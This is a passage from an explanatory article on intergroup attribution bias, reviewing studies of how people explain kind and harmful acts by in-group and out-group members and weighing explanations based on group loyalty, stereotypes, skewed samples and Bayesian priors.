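In a related experiment, reported in *The effect of news coverage concerning the opponents' reaction to a concession*, Israeli Jews read a news report about a concession that Israel had proposed. They valued it more when the report said the Palestinians had rejected it than when it said they had accepted it. Dislike of the proposer cannot explain the difference, because the proposal came from their own side. The readers seem to have treated the Palestinians' acceptance as a sign that Israel was giving away too much.

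Other evidence suggests that suspicion of motives only partly explains why people devalue concessions. In *Affirming The Self To Promote Agreement With Another*, Ward, Atkins and colleagues (2011) studied reactions to a concession from a professor. Participants who had first thought about an important personal value were less inclined to belittle the concession relative to one the professor had not offered. A better opinion of the professor's reasons did not explain this effect. Ward and colleagues concluded that the exercise affected participants' motivation, so people may devalue an offer partly because accepting it feels like a defeat.

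*Disagreement Spillovers* (2024) proposes another route, which doesn't require the listener to doubt the speaker's sincerity. It concerns economic advice from someone whose moral views the listener rejects. The advice lost much of its influence when the same person made the moral statement and gave the advice, and much less when different people did. Moral agreement added little or no influence. In the paper's model, the listener comes to see the recommended action as the sort of thing "they" do, and so avoids it. People could reject an adversary's good idea for the same reason.

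### When suspicion is reasonable

Adversaries do make insincere offers. In September 1938 Hitler said that the Sudetenland was his last territorial demand in Europe, and within six months German troops were in Prague. Con artists also do small favours to win trust. *Preferring balanced vs. advantageous peace agreements* (2010), a study of Israeli attitudes to a two-state solution, argues that when people in a negotiation are unsure what a proposal is worth, they can reasonably consider who supports it, so the belief that "what is good for them is bad for us" is not necessarily irrational.

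This makes the experiments with false labels weaker evidence of bias than they first appear. An American who marked down an arms plan labelled Soviet may have reasoned that Moscow knew more than he did about Soviet missiles. He had no way of knowing the label was false, and a true one would have been evidence about the plan. The experiments measure how much the source changes people's judgement, but not how much it should. Even the Stanford students have a partial defence, since a university will presumably choose the compromise that requires less of it. Its choice is therefore some evidence of which concession is smaller, though much weaker evidence of which plan would do more against apartheid.

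Under Kelley's discounting principle, the woman with the wallet is right to give the man less credit if she saw two policemen watching him. If she saw none and assumes that there must have been one somewhere, she is explaining the act away. She is also biased if she notices the policemen when a rival supporter returns her wallet but overlooks them when a fellow supporter does. The amount he gave up matters too, because a dishonest person has little reason to return £200 when nobody is watching. How much one such act should change her opinion depends on how often dishonest people would do the same, and it may be only a little. Statesmen have used similar reasoning to dismiss rivals' concessions.

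Her suspicion is much harder to defend if no evidence could count against it. Suppose she sees calculation in every kindness that takes little sacrifice, and an exceptional man behind every kindness that takes a lot. Then a rival supporter can do nothing to improve her opinion of the others.

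## What tests across religious, ethnic and national groups found

Psychologists had begun to test how members of one group explain the behavior of members of another before Pettigrew published his idea in 1979. Most used written stories, because a researcher can change a character's group and leave the rest of the story the same. Duncan's videotapes did not allow this, since different men had to play the parts. Stories can also describe kind acts as well as harmful ones, so one experiment can test both of Pettigrew's claims.

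### A story and a choice of explanations

Finchilescu (1991), in *Social Identity Theory and Intergroup Attributions*, describes the design that most of these studies share:

1. Participants read short stories, called vignettes, in which someone does something kind or harmful.
2. The researcher varies the group that this person belongs to.
3. After each vignette, participants pick an explanation from a short list that mixes internal and external ones.
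4. The researcher works out how often participants picked an internal explanation for each combination of group and act.

Miles Hewstone, a British social psychologist, named two patterns that can appear in these figures. In the categorization effect, people give more internal explanations for a kind act, and fewer for a harmful one, when the actor belongs to their in-group. In the outcome effect, people give more internal explanations for their in-group's kind acts than for its harmful ones, and do the reverse for the out-group. In the table of the driver in the rain, the categorization effect is a difference between the two cells in a row, and the outcome effect is one between the two cells in a column.

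Pettigrew compared out-group acts with in-group acts, so his claims predict the categorization effect. The outcome effect for the out-group is a more demanding test. According to Finchilescu, people in these studies generally gave more internal explanations for kind acts than for harmful ones, whichever group the actor came from. An observer has to be quite suspicious of an out-group to overcome this tendency and attribute its harmful acts to character more often than its kind ones. An outcome effect found only for the in-group is weak evidence of bias, because someone who thinks well of everybody would show it too.

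### The clearest result and its faults

Taylor and Jaggi (1974), in *Ethnocentrism and Causal Attribution in a South Indian Context*, asked Hindu office clerks in India to explain desirable and undesirable acts by Hindus and Muslims. The clerks gave internal explanations for Hindus' desirable acts and external explanations for their undesirable ones. They did the opposite for Muslims, so the study found the full pattern of the ultimate attribution error in its strong form.

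Finchilescu lists several criticisms of the design by later researchers, including Pettigrew and Hewstone. Taylor and Jaggi had no Muslim participants, so they could not tell whether the clerks were siding with their own group or applying a stereotype that Muslims might share, as the Black boys in Sagar and Schofield's experiment shared one about Black people. The clerks also did a task about stereotypes before they explained anything, which may have prompted their answers. Finally, Taylor and Jaggi offered only one internal explanation for each act but several external ones. This imbalance would lower the number of internal answers for Hindus and Muslims alike, so it could hardly create a difference between them.

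Studies that included both sides gave more mixed results. Also in 1974, Mann and Taylor questioned English-speaking and French-speaking students in Canada. Both groups tended to explain French Canadians' acts more favourably, so the English speakers favoured the out-group. Stephan (1977) gave vignettes to Anglo, Chicano (Mexican American) and Black schoolchildren in the United States. Chicano and Black children explained their own group's acts more generously than the other children did, but Anglo children showed no such bias.

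In 1979 Duncan extended his experiment with the ambiguous shove to Black observers. As Finchilescu reports, they too judged the incident more violent when a Black man did the shoving. But they gave more internal explanations for the White man's shove, whereas the White observers in 1976 had given more for the Black man's. A shared stereotype could explain why both groups judged the Black man's shove more violent, but not why each group gave more internal explanations when the shover belonged to the other group.

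Hewstone and Ward (1985) questioned Malays and Chinese in Malaysia and in Singapore. In both countries, the Malays gave more internal explanations for kind acts by Malays than for those by Chinese, and fewer for harmful acts. The Chinese in Malaysia tended to favour the Malays in their explanations, while the Chinese in Singapore explained both groups' acts alike.

In Finchilescu's tally of these studies, six of the ten groups of observers who explained kind acts favoured their own side, two favoured the out-group and two showed no difference. Of the twelve groups who explained harmful acts, eight favoured their own side. The tally does not separate marginal results from significant ones, so it may overstate support for the theory. Even so, the bias is common, though a sizeable minority of groups do not show it.

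### Northern Ireland

Hunter and Stringer (1999), in *Attributional Bias and Identity in a Conflict Region*, gave vignettes to 114 boys aged 14 and 15 (55 Protestant and 59 Catholic) from religiously segregated schools in Northern Ireland. Because the words "Protestant" and "Catholic" were sensitive in the classroom, the researchers signalled the characters' religion through their names and schools, such as David Cavendish of Ballymena Grammar School and Patrick O'Hagan of Saint Joseph's Secondary School.

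Each boy imagined that the actor was behaving towards him, in one of four situations:

- The actor gives him a lift on a rainy day, or drives through a puddle and splashes him.
- The actor helps him after a fall from his bicycle, or walks on.
- The actor serves him extra fish and chips, or short-changes him.
- The actor returns a parent's lost wage packet, or runs off with it.

Each situation had a kind and a harmful version, and each version was written once with a Protestant actor and once with a Catholic one, which made 16 vignettes. Every vignette had two internal explanations, such as "that's just the way he is", and two external ones, such as that everyone who comes into the shop gets a large portion. A boy who answered at random would pick an internal explanation half the time. The table gives the proportion of the boys' choices that were internal.

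| | Kind act, in-group | Kind act, out-group | Harmful act, in-group | Harmful act, out-group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Catholic boys** | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| **Protestant boys** | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The Catholic boys showed the categorization effect for both kinds of act. They attributed a Catholic's kind acts to character more often than a Protestant's, and a Catholic's harmful acts less often. Both differences were statistically significant but small. Each boy explained four vignettes of each type, so the gap of 0.08 for kind acts is a difference of about one answer for every three boys, and the gap of 0.06 for harmful acts is about one for every four.

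The Catholic boys did not show the outcome effect for the out-group. They gave internal explanations for 48% of Protestants' harmful acts and 52% of their kind ones, a small difference in the opposite direction from the one the theory predicts. Taylor and Jaggi's clerks had attributed Muslims' harmful acts to character and their good ones to circumstances, but these boys thought character was about as likely to explain a Protestant's theft of a wage packet as his return of one. They were a little less generous to Protestants than to Catholics, but they did not assume the worst of them.

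The Protestant boys showed no categorization effect. They gave more internal explanations for kind acts than for harmful ones, and did so nearly as much for Catholics as for Protestants. Because they were generous to both groups, their explanations of Protestant acts alone would have wrongly suggested loyalty to their own group.

Hunter and Stringer suggest another explanation, that the Protestant boys may have regarded a kind Catholic as a special case, "not like other Catholics", which is one of Pettigrew's four ways of explaining kindness away. The forced choice between internal and external explanations cannot detect this, because exceptional character and unusual effort are both internal causes. A boy who explains a kind act away by either route looks as generous as one who sincerely admires the actor, so vignette studies may underestimate the bias. But the suggestion also makes any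 answer fit the theory, because a boy who denies the Catholic a good character is biased and one who grants it may be treating him as an exception. To tell whether the suggestion is right, researchers would have to ask how typical of Catholics the boys thought the kind actor was. Hunter and Stringer did not ask this, and they admit that they arrived at the interpretation after seeing the results.

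### Hewstone's verdict on "ultimate"

In *The 'Ultimate Attribution Error'?* (1990), Hewstone reviewed 19 studies. As Hunter and Stringer summarise the review, he found clear evidence of bias in how people explain good and bad acts, success and failure, and differences between groups. He did not find that people always favour their own group or run down others, and a typical study showed the bias on some measures but not others. The evidence therefore did not justify the word "ultimate", which suggests an error that people can hardly avoid.

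In 1979 Greenberg and Rosenfield measured how ethnocentric White participants were, meaning how strongly they preferred their own group. They then showed them videotapes of Black and White people succeeding or failing at a test of extrasensory perception, a task for which people probably have no racial stereotype. Highly ethnocentric participants attributed Black people's successes to luck more than White people's, and Black people's failures to lack of ability more than White people's. Participants low in ethnocentrism tended to do the opposite in both cases.

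Greenberg and Rosenfield's experiment is one of the few to test the limit that Pettigrew placed on his claim, and the result supports him. It also gives a reason to be careful with the other experiments. If Greenberg and Rosenfield had not measured ethnocentrism, the results from the two kinds of participant might have cancelled out, and they would have reported little or no bias. Finchilescu thought it remarkable that they took people's attitudes into account at all, and most of the vignette studies did not.

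Other studies of achievement show that the bias researchers find depends on which explanations are offered. Hewstone, Jaspars and Lalljee (1982) asked English boys at fee-charging public schools to explain the exam results of boys at their own kind of school and at state comprehensives. They attributed the comprehensive boy's failure more to lack of ability, and the public schoolboy's failure more to lack of effort. Both causes are internal, so simply counting internal explanations would have missed this bias. Hewstone, Wagner and Machleit (1989) compared German and Turkish teenagers in West Germany and found bias only in explanations that involved luck. German pupils blamed bad luck more for German failures than for Turkish ones, while Turkish pupils showed a bias against their own group, crediting good luck more for Turkish successes than for German ones.

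Evidence on how people explain differences between groups points more consistently towards bias. In Hong Kong, Hewstone, Bond and Wan (1983) asked students at a prestigious university and a less prestigious one to explain differences between the two, such as why graduates of one got better jobs. Students at each preferred the explanations that flattered their own university.

### Favouring one's own side without blaming the other

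A person can explain an in-group member's acts generously without explaining an out-group member's acts harshly. The categorization effect does not distinguish generosity from harshness, because extra credit for the in-group and extra blame for the out-group can produce the same gap between the groups.

*Intergroup Attributions and Affective Consequences in Majority and Minority Groups* (Islam and Hewstone, 1993) reported three experiments in Bangladesh, where Muslims are the majority and Hindus a minority. Participants rated the cause of each act on four scales, rather than making a forced choice. The scales measured whether the cause lay inside the actor, whether it would last, whether other people could control it, and whether it would affect much else that the actor did. Both Muslims and Hindus favoured their own group, but only the Muslims also disparaged the other. In the third experiment,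 the Hindus' bias grew when the researchers drew attention to the two religions, which supports Pettigrew's prediction that the bias is stronger when people are aware of group membership.

Research in India and Pakistan gave a similar result. *Indonesian Civilians’ Attributions for Anti-Chinese Violence During the May 1998 Riots* (Himawan, Louis and Pohlman, 2022) lists three earlier studies from outside the West that did not fully support Pettigrew. In one of them, Khan and Liu (2008) gave hypothetical scenarios to 148 Indians (91 Hindus and 57 Muslims) and 145 Pakistanis (107 Muslims and 38 Hindus). They found little support for the claim that people blame an out-group's harmful acts on disposition. They found considerable support, though not in every group, for the claim that people attribute an out-group's kind acts to circumstances. Overall, participants favoured their in-group more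 than they disparaged the out-group.

Himawan and colleagues go too far in concluding that these studies found no intergroup bias, because Khan and Liu found plenty of it in explanations of kind acts. But the studies did not find bias in explanations of harmful acts, the kind that matters most for conflict. People who withhold credit from a neighbour of another religion will be slow to befriend him, whereas people who see malice in his accidents may want to retaliate. The bias about kind acts may not always be the stronger of the two, however. It was slightly the less common in Finchilescu's tally of the older studies, and the Catholic boys in Northern Ireland showed both to about the same degree.

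### Status and numbers

Researchers have often explained the missing biases by each group's position in its society. *Why are some countries rich and others poor?* (2024), which concerns how people explain inequality between countries, makes the general point that favouritism is very common between groups of equal standing but may shrink or even reverse between unequal ones. The table shows the groups' positions in three of the studies above.

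| Observers | Position | How they explained acts |
|---|---|---|
| Malays in Malaysia | Majority, politically dominant | Favoured their own group |
| Chinese in Malaysia | Minority, economically successful but facing discrimination | Tended to favour the Malays |
| Malays in Singapore | Minority | Favoured their own group |
| Chinese in Singapore | Majority | No difference |
| Muslims in Bangladesh | Majority | Favoured their own group and disparaged Hindus |
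| Hindus in Bangladesh | Minority | Favoured their own group only |
| Catholics in Northern Ireland | Minority, lower status | Favoured their own group |
| Protestants in Northern Ireland | Majority, higher status | No difference |

Group size alone does not explain the pattern, since some majorities and some minorities showed the bias while others did not. It also isn't clear who counts as a minority. Hunter and Stringer point out that Catholics are outnumbered in Northern Ireland but form a large majority in Ireland as a whole, which many of them feel is the country they live in.

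Group status seems a more promising explanation. Hunter and Stringer argue that a low-status group that has begun to challenge its position will insist on its own merits, as Catholics in Northern Ireland did, while a group secure in its high status can be generous. They expected Protestants to become less generous if they felt threatened. Hewstone and Ward explained their results similarly. They described the Chinese in Malaysia as a fearful minority who played down their own merits, the Malays in Singapore as a minority striving for recognition, and the Chinese in Singapore as a group that already had recognition and so did not need to assert itself.

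This account is weak because it explains opposite results by nearly the same circumstance. On this account, a minority that favours itself is striving and one that favours the majority is afraid, but nobody measured either striving or fear. Finchilescu objects that such explanations came after the fact. She also notes that White Americans, who did not have low status, were biased in Duncan's experiment. She instead asked people how they saw the relations between their groups.

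Finchilescu tested the status explanation in Durban, South Africa, with Black and White residents in one study and men and women in another. She measured whether they thought the status difference between the groups was legitimate and whether they expected it to last, then gave them vignettes about individuals. In related studies she also asked people to explain inequality between the groups and to assign blame for a crime. People's views of the hierarchy, especially of its legitimacy, affected how they explained inequality and whom they blamed for crimes, but generally not how they explained what individuals did. Finchilescu suggests that the vignettes may not have made people think about the groups, or that people saw the characters as untypical of their groups. Either may be true, but she tested the explanation directly on the kind of vignette it was meant to cover, and the results gave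 it little support.

Finchilescu also ran two experiments with Tajfel's minimal groups, which are distinguished by little more than a label. She asked participants to explain the successes and failures of members of both groups. Participants who marked their own group's work more generously also tended to explain its results more generously, but both biases were weaker and less consistent than she had expected. She attributed this to problems with the technique and a status difference she had accidentally created between the groups. The experiments therefore leave it uncertain whether a label alone is enough to distort explanations, as it is enough to distort how people divide money.

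### Riots and open conflict

Pettigrew expected the bias to be strongest between groups with a history of intense conflict, so a scenario about a lift in the rain is only a mild test of his prediction. Some researchers have asked about real violence instead. Amarina, Hornsey and Gallois (2009), in *Intergroup attribution bias in the context of extreme intergroup conflict*, gave 282 Indonesians a newspaper article about a violent incident in Ambon, a city where Christians and Muslims had recently fought. Both Christians and Muslims gave stronger dispositional explanations for violence by the other side than for violence by their own. They did so whichever side the article named as the attackers, so they seem to have held this judgement before reading it. Only the Christians also gave stronger situational explanations for their own side's violence.

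Ruback and Singh (2007), in *Ingroup Bias, Intergroup Contact and the Attribution of Blame for Riots*, found that Hindu students who had more contact with Muslims assigned less blame to the offenders in a riot. Hindus who lived in mixed neighbourhoods were also less likely to blame the Muslim community. Contact may make people less ready to blame, or Hindus who already distrust Muslims may avoid them and live elsewhere.

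Himawan and colleagues studied how Indonesians explain the riots of May 1998, in which crowds looted, killed and raped, and Chinese Indonesians suffered most. In 2020 they asked 128 Pribumi (Indonesians whose ancestors came from the Malay archipelago) and 100 Chinese Indonesians to rate six possible causes from 1 to 7. They classed three causes as external (the Asian financial crisis, anger at the government and anger at the police) and three as internal (anti-Chinese prejudice, criminal motives and the government's scapegoating of Chinese Indonesians). The Pribumi, whose group had been involved in the violence, rated all three external causes higher than the Chinese Indonesians did, and all three internal causes lower.

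The pattern is unusually consistent, but the differences were modest, between about half a point and one point on the scale. Pribumi men and women both ranked anti-Chinese prejudice second among the six causes, after anger at the government. They gave more weight to circumstances than the victims' group did, but they did not deny that prejudice had played a part. Scapegoating by the government is also an odd choice for an internal cause because, as the researchers acknowledge, a Pribumi who saw the military regime as an oppressor would consider it external. The researchers recruited participants through their own contacts and social media, so the sample may not represent either group well.

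The researchers also tested whether the two groups differed simply because they had learned about the riots from different sources. They found no difference in how much each group relied on television, newspapers, the internet, friends, family or personal experience, and concluded that people had interpreted the same sources differently. That conclusion does not quite follow, because a Chinese Indonesian and a Pribumi who both relied on their friends may have heard very different stories.

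None of these studies can show that conflict strengthens the bias, because each looked at a single conflict without comparing it with a peaceful setting. Surveys of riots also cover only harm, so they leave out half of Pettigrew's proposal. Khandelwal and colleagues (2014) came closer to a comparison by studying Muslim adolescents in Kashmir, which has a long history of conflict, and in Delhi. Himawan and colleagues count their study among those that did not fully support Pettigrew.

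### Recent evidence

Researchers still cite Taylor and Jaggi's result after half a century, but nobody seems to have published a direct replication of it or of the other vignette studies since 2015, nor a meta-analysis of them. This matters because most of the evidence comes from small samples and dates from before psychologists routinely registered their predictions in advance. Each study also made many comparisons, so some of the significant results will be due to chance.

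The closest recent review, *Ability or luck* (2023), covers how people explain success, not kindness and harm between religious or ethnic groups. It describes a tendency to credit men's success to ability and women's to luck, and calls this an instance of the ultimate attribution error. The label fits badly when women do the same, as they did in several of the 1970s experiments that Finchilescu reviews, because those women were discounting their own group's success.

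A newer method does not use a list of ready-made explanations. In *Asymmetric cognitive learning mechanisms underlying the persistence of intergroup bias* (2024), participants learned from experience how competitive or cooperative individual members of their own group and another group were. When one out-group member behaved badly, participants came to expect the same of the others, but they did not generalise from good behaviour. With their own group, they generalised equally from both. They treated the cooperative outsider as an exception, much as Pettigrew would have predicted. However, the experiment measured what participants expected of people, not how they explained people's behaviour.

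## Why people do it, and when it counts as an error

Psychologists have three main explanations for why people judge an out-group's acts more harshly than their own group's. People may be protecting their group's standing, fitting each act to what they already expect of the other group, or judging sensibly from unrepresentative experience. One person could do all three, but the explanations make different predictions.

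| | Protecting the group's standing | Fitting acts to expectations | Learning from a skewed sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is biased** | Each group, in its own favour | Anyone who holds the expectation, including members of the group it concerns | Anyone who met the group late or seldom |
| **Groups that differ only by a label** | Bias appears at once | No bias, unless people expect the worst of outsiders in general | No bias until people have some experience of the groups |
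| **What increases the bias** | A threat to the group | A stronger stereotype | Less contact, or distinctive traits that are bad |

### Protecting the group's standing

Tajfel and Turner developed social identity theory partly to explain the minimal group experiments. The theory holds that people want to think well of themselves and that their groups are part of who they are, so they try to see their own group as better than others. One easy way to do this is to explain the two groups' behaviour differently. For example, a football supporter can protect her club's good name by blaming its hooliganism on drink and the rival club's on bad character.

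If the theory is right, the bias should grow when something threatens the group. Hunters and environmentalists did describe each other in more biased language after such a threat. People who identify strongly with their group should also show more bias, but Hunter and Stringer found only a weak link between identification and bias among Northern Irish schoolboys.

Minimal groups offer a cleaner test of the theory. In the first of Finchilescu's two experiments, 56 Oxford pupils aged 13 and 14 learned that they were "over-estimators" or "under-estimators" of dots, though she had assigned them at random. They then marked word-search puzzles that unnamed members of each group had supposedly completed, some well and some badly, and rated how far ability, effort, luck and task difficulty explained each result. They gave good work by their own group an average of 81% and good work by the other group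 79%, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Their explanations did not favour their own group, and if anything, the under-estimators blamed their own group's failures more on lack of ability and effort.

Finchilescu suspected that "over-estimator" sounded better than "under-estimator". She repeated the experiment with 44 pupils, supposedly grouped by how they saw ambiguous pictures, such as a duck that can also look like a rabbit. Both groups attributed the other group's successes to luck and easy puzzles more than they did their own, as the theory predicts. But only one group, Theta, tended to blame the other's failures, more than its own, on lack of ability and effort. The pupils turned out to know the word "theta" from mathematics but had not heard of "sigma", the other group's name.

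The link between generous marks and generous explanations was strongest when pupils explained successes by ability and effort (correlations of 0.54 and 0.41). Either loyalty or an honest opinion that one puzzle was better done than another could produce this link. The pupils sat close together and some compared their labels, which may have made the groups less convincing.

Dunham, Baron and Carey (2011) found clearer bias in younger children. In three experiments with 140 five-year-olds, they assigned the children to groups at random and gave them no reason to think that either group was better or that the two were competing. The children still attributed better behaviour to unfamiliar children from their own group and were more likely to expect them to return a favour. They also took in good information about their own group more readily. A group label was enough to bias these children,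 but self-esteem need not be the reason. A child who expects teammates to return favours may assume that people in any group look after their own members.

### Fitting acts to expectations

If people interpret an act by what they already believe about the group, they will do so for their own group as well as for others. This explains results that loyalty cannot. For example, Black boys rated Black characters' behaviour as meaner, and people blamed an accountant's character for embezzlement more than for assault. It also explains why people can be generous to an out-group of which they expect good things, as northern Italians were about southerners' warmth. It explains bias between minimal groups less well, because nobody has a stereotype of people who over-estimate dots. To account for that bias, we would have to assume that people expect the worst of outsiders in general.

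In *Asymmetric cognitive learning mechanisms underlying the persistence of intergroup bias*, Orit Nafcha and Uri Hertz asked 680 people to play a computer game in which they collected stars on a grid with four other players. In the versions with teams, two of these players had the participant's team colour and two had another. Any player could give up a move to "zap" someone, which put that person out of the game for three turns. The other players were computer programs, and the two teams' programs behaved identically. Participants still zapped the other team more than their own, even when none of the programs zapped anyone. They were also slightly more careful to stay off squares where a player from the other team could zap them, which suggests that they expected to be attacked.

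Nafcha and Hertz fitted a mathematical model to the choices of 132 participants who had met both teams and both peaceful and aggressive players. The clearest group difference was in the starting point, as participants were readier to zap the other team whatever its players did. This readiness could have come from expecting an attack or from wanting to beat the other team. Participants also seemed to generalise less from outsiders' good behaviour, but the estimated range for this effect included zero.

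After the game, participants rated the other players' intentions. They thought players who zapped had meant more harm than players who did not, but Nafcha and Hertz report no difference in how harmful participants thought each team's intentions were. Participants did rate their own teammates as more eager to win stars for themselves. This is one of the few direct measures of how people explain acts in minimal groups, and it suggests that people can treat outsiders worse without believing that outsiders mean more harm.

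### Learning from a skewed sample

The third explanation does not depend on loyalty or an existing stereotype. Suppose a woman gets to know her own club's supporters first. Most are friendly, and a few drink too much. Later she meets the rival club's supporters, who are just as friendly, though a few are quarrelsome. Friendliness does not distinguish the rivals from the people she already knows, so she remembers them mainly as quarrelsome.

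Alves, Koch and Unkelbach (2018), in *A Cognitive-Ecological Explanation of Intergroup Biases*, argue that biases against out-groups and minorities often arise because people usually meet these groups later than their own. People associate a new group with whatever makes it different from the groups they already know. Good traits are common and most groups share them, so the differences tend to be bad. In three experiments, participants formed impressions of two fictional groups, one after the other, with equal numbers of good and bad traits. They preferred the first group as long as the traits unique to each group were bad.

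The finding has held up better than much of the older work on attribution. Gleibs and Albayrak-Aydemir (2021), in *How robust is the cognitive-ecological explanation of intergroup biases*, repeated the central test in a preregistered study of 361 people and found the same preference, with a small to medium effect. FORRT's atlas, part of a public record of replication attempts, lists a second successful replication of *A Cognitive-Ecological Explanation of Intergroup Biases* and a check that reproduced the paper's results from its original data.

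Five later studies by Johanna Woitzel and Hans Alves, with 2,615 participants, show that the order in which people meet groups matters more than whether they belong to one. *Our Cognitive Bias Toward Novel, Negative Information May Make New Social Groups*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes one study in which participants met 18 aliens from three species, one species at a time. People liked a species less the later they met it when the species shared good traits and differed in bad ones, and more when the species shared bad traits and differed in good ones. Loyalty cannot explain this reversal, since nobody belonged to any of the species. Whether a species was in the majority made no difference. The order effect also appeared when people rated groups of male and female friends, one of which matched their own gender.

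People seem to notice what is new about a group when it helps them tell that group from another, and novelty alone does not seem to be enough. *Beyond mere novelty* reports three experiments in which people remembered new traits better when the traits belonged to a second group than when they belonged to a familiar group or to no group.

The skewed sample can also come from other people. Ruhr University Bochum's *The Minority Dilemma in Media Reports* (2025) describes a study of more than 900 people which suggests that reports so often mention that someone belongs to a minority because people tend to notice and mention whatever is unusual, not because of prejudice. Since news is mostly bad, readers repeatedly see minorities named in connection with bad events, while the majority's part in similar events goes unmentioned.

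People also skew their samples by choosing whom to deal with. Bai, Fiske and Griffiths (2022), in *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes*, show how this can happen to someone who reasons well. A person who knows nothing about a group might estimate a one-half chance that a member will help her. Her estimate rises to two thirds after one helpful encounter and three quarters after a second, while her estimate for groups she has not tried stays at one half. She therefore keeps returning to the first group and never learns that the others are equally helpful.

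To test this, the researchers asked people to run a business in a fictional city and seek help 40 times, each time from one of four groups. Members of every group helped 90% of the time. People who chose for themselves went to their favourite group 22 times on average and to their least favourite five times. They estimated that the favourite would help 86 times in 100 and the least favourite 42 times. When the program sent participants to every group equally often, their estimates were much closer together, at 93 and 76. A second experiment, with 2,005 people, found a smaller effect in the same direction. Chance decided which group each person came to prefer, so this mechanism does not explain why a whole society shares the same stereotype.

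In *Tabula rasa agents display emergent in-group behavior*, Köster, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2025) simulated eight red and eight blue players, each controlled by a neural network that started with random settings and learned only from rewards. Colour had no effect on the rewards. The players still came to prefer partners of their own colour, with whom they had more practice, and the preference shrank as they met more of the other colour. Seeing the other colour from behind a wall did not reduce it, because the players needed rewarding encounters to learn. The simulation shows that a preference for one's own group can arise without any wish to favour it, but not how much of the human preference arises this way.

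Most of these experiments measured liking, memory or expectations and did not ask people to explain an act. They bear on attribution mainly by showing how an honest person can come to hold a low opinion of a group, which she will then use to interpret what its members do.

### A Bayesian example

Bayes' rule describes how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a woman believes 30% of rival supporters and 5% of her fellow supporters are hostile to people like her. These are her priors, the beliefs she holds before she sees what someone does. In a situation where someone could cause harm, a hostile person does so with probability 0.8, and a benign person does so by accident or carelessness with probability 0.1. In a situation where someone could be kind, a hostile person is kind with probability 0.4, perhaps out of politeness or calculation, and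 a benign person with probability 0.6.

Now a man knocks over her drink. If he is a rival supporter, she can imagine 100 rival supporters in his place. Thirty are hostile, and 24 of those would knock over the drink. Seventy are benign, and seven of those would do it by accident. So 24 of the 31 who would do it are hostile, and her belief that he is hostile should rise to 0.77. If he is a fellow supporter, four hostile people and between nine and ten benign ones out of 100 would do it, so her belief that he is hostile should be 0.30.

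| Her belief that the man is hostile | Rival supporter | Fellow supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Before he does anything | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| After one harm | 0.77 | 0.30 |
| After one kind act instead | 0.22 | 0.03 |

She concludes that the rival is probably hostile and that the fellow supporter probably had an accident, although both men did the same thing. If the rival had been kind instead, she would still think there was a 22% chance that he was hostile. These beliefs closely resemble the ones Pettigrew described, but she has not reasoned badly. She used the same rule and the same evidence for both men, and her conclusions differ only because her priors do.

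The example also shows why harm counts for more than kindness. A harm is eight times as probable from a hostile person as from a benign one (a likelihood ratio of eight), so it multiplies the odds of hostility by eight. Most people are kind some of the time, so a kind act reduces the odds only to two thirds of what they were. If the rival knocks over her drink and then does five kind things for her, her belief that the rival is hostile ends at 0.31, slightly above where it started. A sixth kind act lowers it to 0.23. It takes six kind acts to undo one harm, and the same would be true for a fellow supporter.

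This calculation does not make her suspicion fair to the man. Seven of the 31 rivals who would knock over her drink would do it by accident, and each of them would face much more suspicion than a fellow supporter who did the same.

### Where error enters

She can reason soundly and still be wrong if her prior is false. If only 5% of rival supporters are hostile, she should put the probability of hostility at 0.30 after the spilled drink, not 0.77. She may have got her 30% figure from news reports or from one bad encounter. Experience could correct her view of individual supporters. For example, if another rival was kind to her five times and never harmed her, her belief that he was hostile would fall from 0.30 to about 0.05. But if she avoids rival supporters, she won't see those acts.

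She can also make a reasoning error by counting her prior twice. Suppose a man in a rival scarf bumps into her in a crowd, and a hostile person is as likely to do this as a benign one. Her belief that he is hostile should then stay at 0.30. Instead she reasons that rivals are often hostile, so he probably shoved her, and that since he shoved her, he is probably hostile. She raises her belief to 0.77, as if she had seen a clear harm. A second such bump raises it to 0.96, and a third to more than 0.99. When a fellow supporter bumps into her, she blames the crowd and her belief stays at 0.05.

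Using beliefs about a group to guess why a member did something unclear is reasonable on its own, because people have to rely on what they already know. The mistake is to treat that guess as a new observation about the group, when it was already based on those beliefs.

In *First Impressions Matter*, Rabin and Schrag (1999) modelled a closely related mistake, confirmatory bias, mathematically. A person starts out thinking two hypotheses are equally likely, then receives a series of signals, each more likely than not to point to the truth. When a signal contradicts the hypothesis they currently favour, they may misread it as support. They don't know they do this, and otherwise apply Bayes' rule perfectly. In the woman's case, this would mean seeing a rival's real kindness as a trick.

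People who misread evidence to fit their current view are, on average, too confident. If they think they have seen six signs for their view and five against, but misread some of the six, the real evidence probably pointed the other way. An outsider who knew about the bias could reasonably favour the opposite hypothesis after hearing their opinion. People who have recently changed their minds tend to be too cautious, because they had long misread evidence that supported their new view. If the bias is strong or each signal is weak, a person may become almost certain of something false and stay so however much evidence arrives. Without the bias, unlimited evidence would always lead them to the truth.

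Rabin and Schrag draw on experiments in which the same information moved people further apart. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) gave studies on whether capital punishment deters crime to 24 of its supporters and 24 of its opponents, and each side reported becoming more convinced of its own view. Later tests of this result were more mixed. Darley and Gross (1983) showed students a nine-year-old girl playing in either a well-off or a poor neighbourhood. Students who saw only this rated her reading at similar school grade levels, on average 4.29 and 3.90. The gap was wider among students who also watched her answer test questions with mixed success, and they seem to have interpreted her answers in light of her background. In research on financial advice, Agnew, Bateman and colleagues found that almost two thirds of participants made choices that fitted a model in which people with limited memory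 use unclear signals to confirm what they already believe.

Such results help distinguish biased reasoning from different priors. In the example of the spilled drink, the woman's suspicion rises for both men after a harm and falls for both after a kind act. If the same clear act makes her think worse of a rival and better of a fellow supporter, her priors alone cannot explain this. She must be reading the act differently, or assuming that hostile rivals behave differently from hostile people in her own club.

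### Whether "error" is the right word

Researchers can call an explanation an error only if they know the right one, and in some experiments they do because they created the cause. Gilbert and Malone give the example of basketball players assigned at random to a well-lit or badly lit gym. If observers rate the players in the dark gym as less able, they are wrong on average, because the two groups are equally good. Jones and Harris could similarly show that readers explained the essays on Castro wrongly, because the writers had argued what a coach instructed them to argue.

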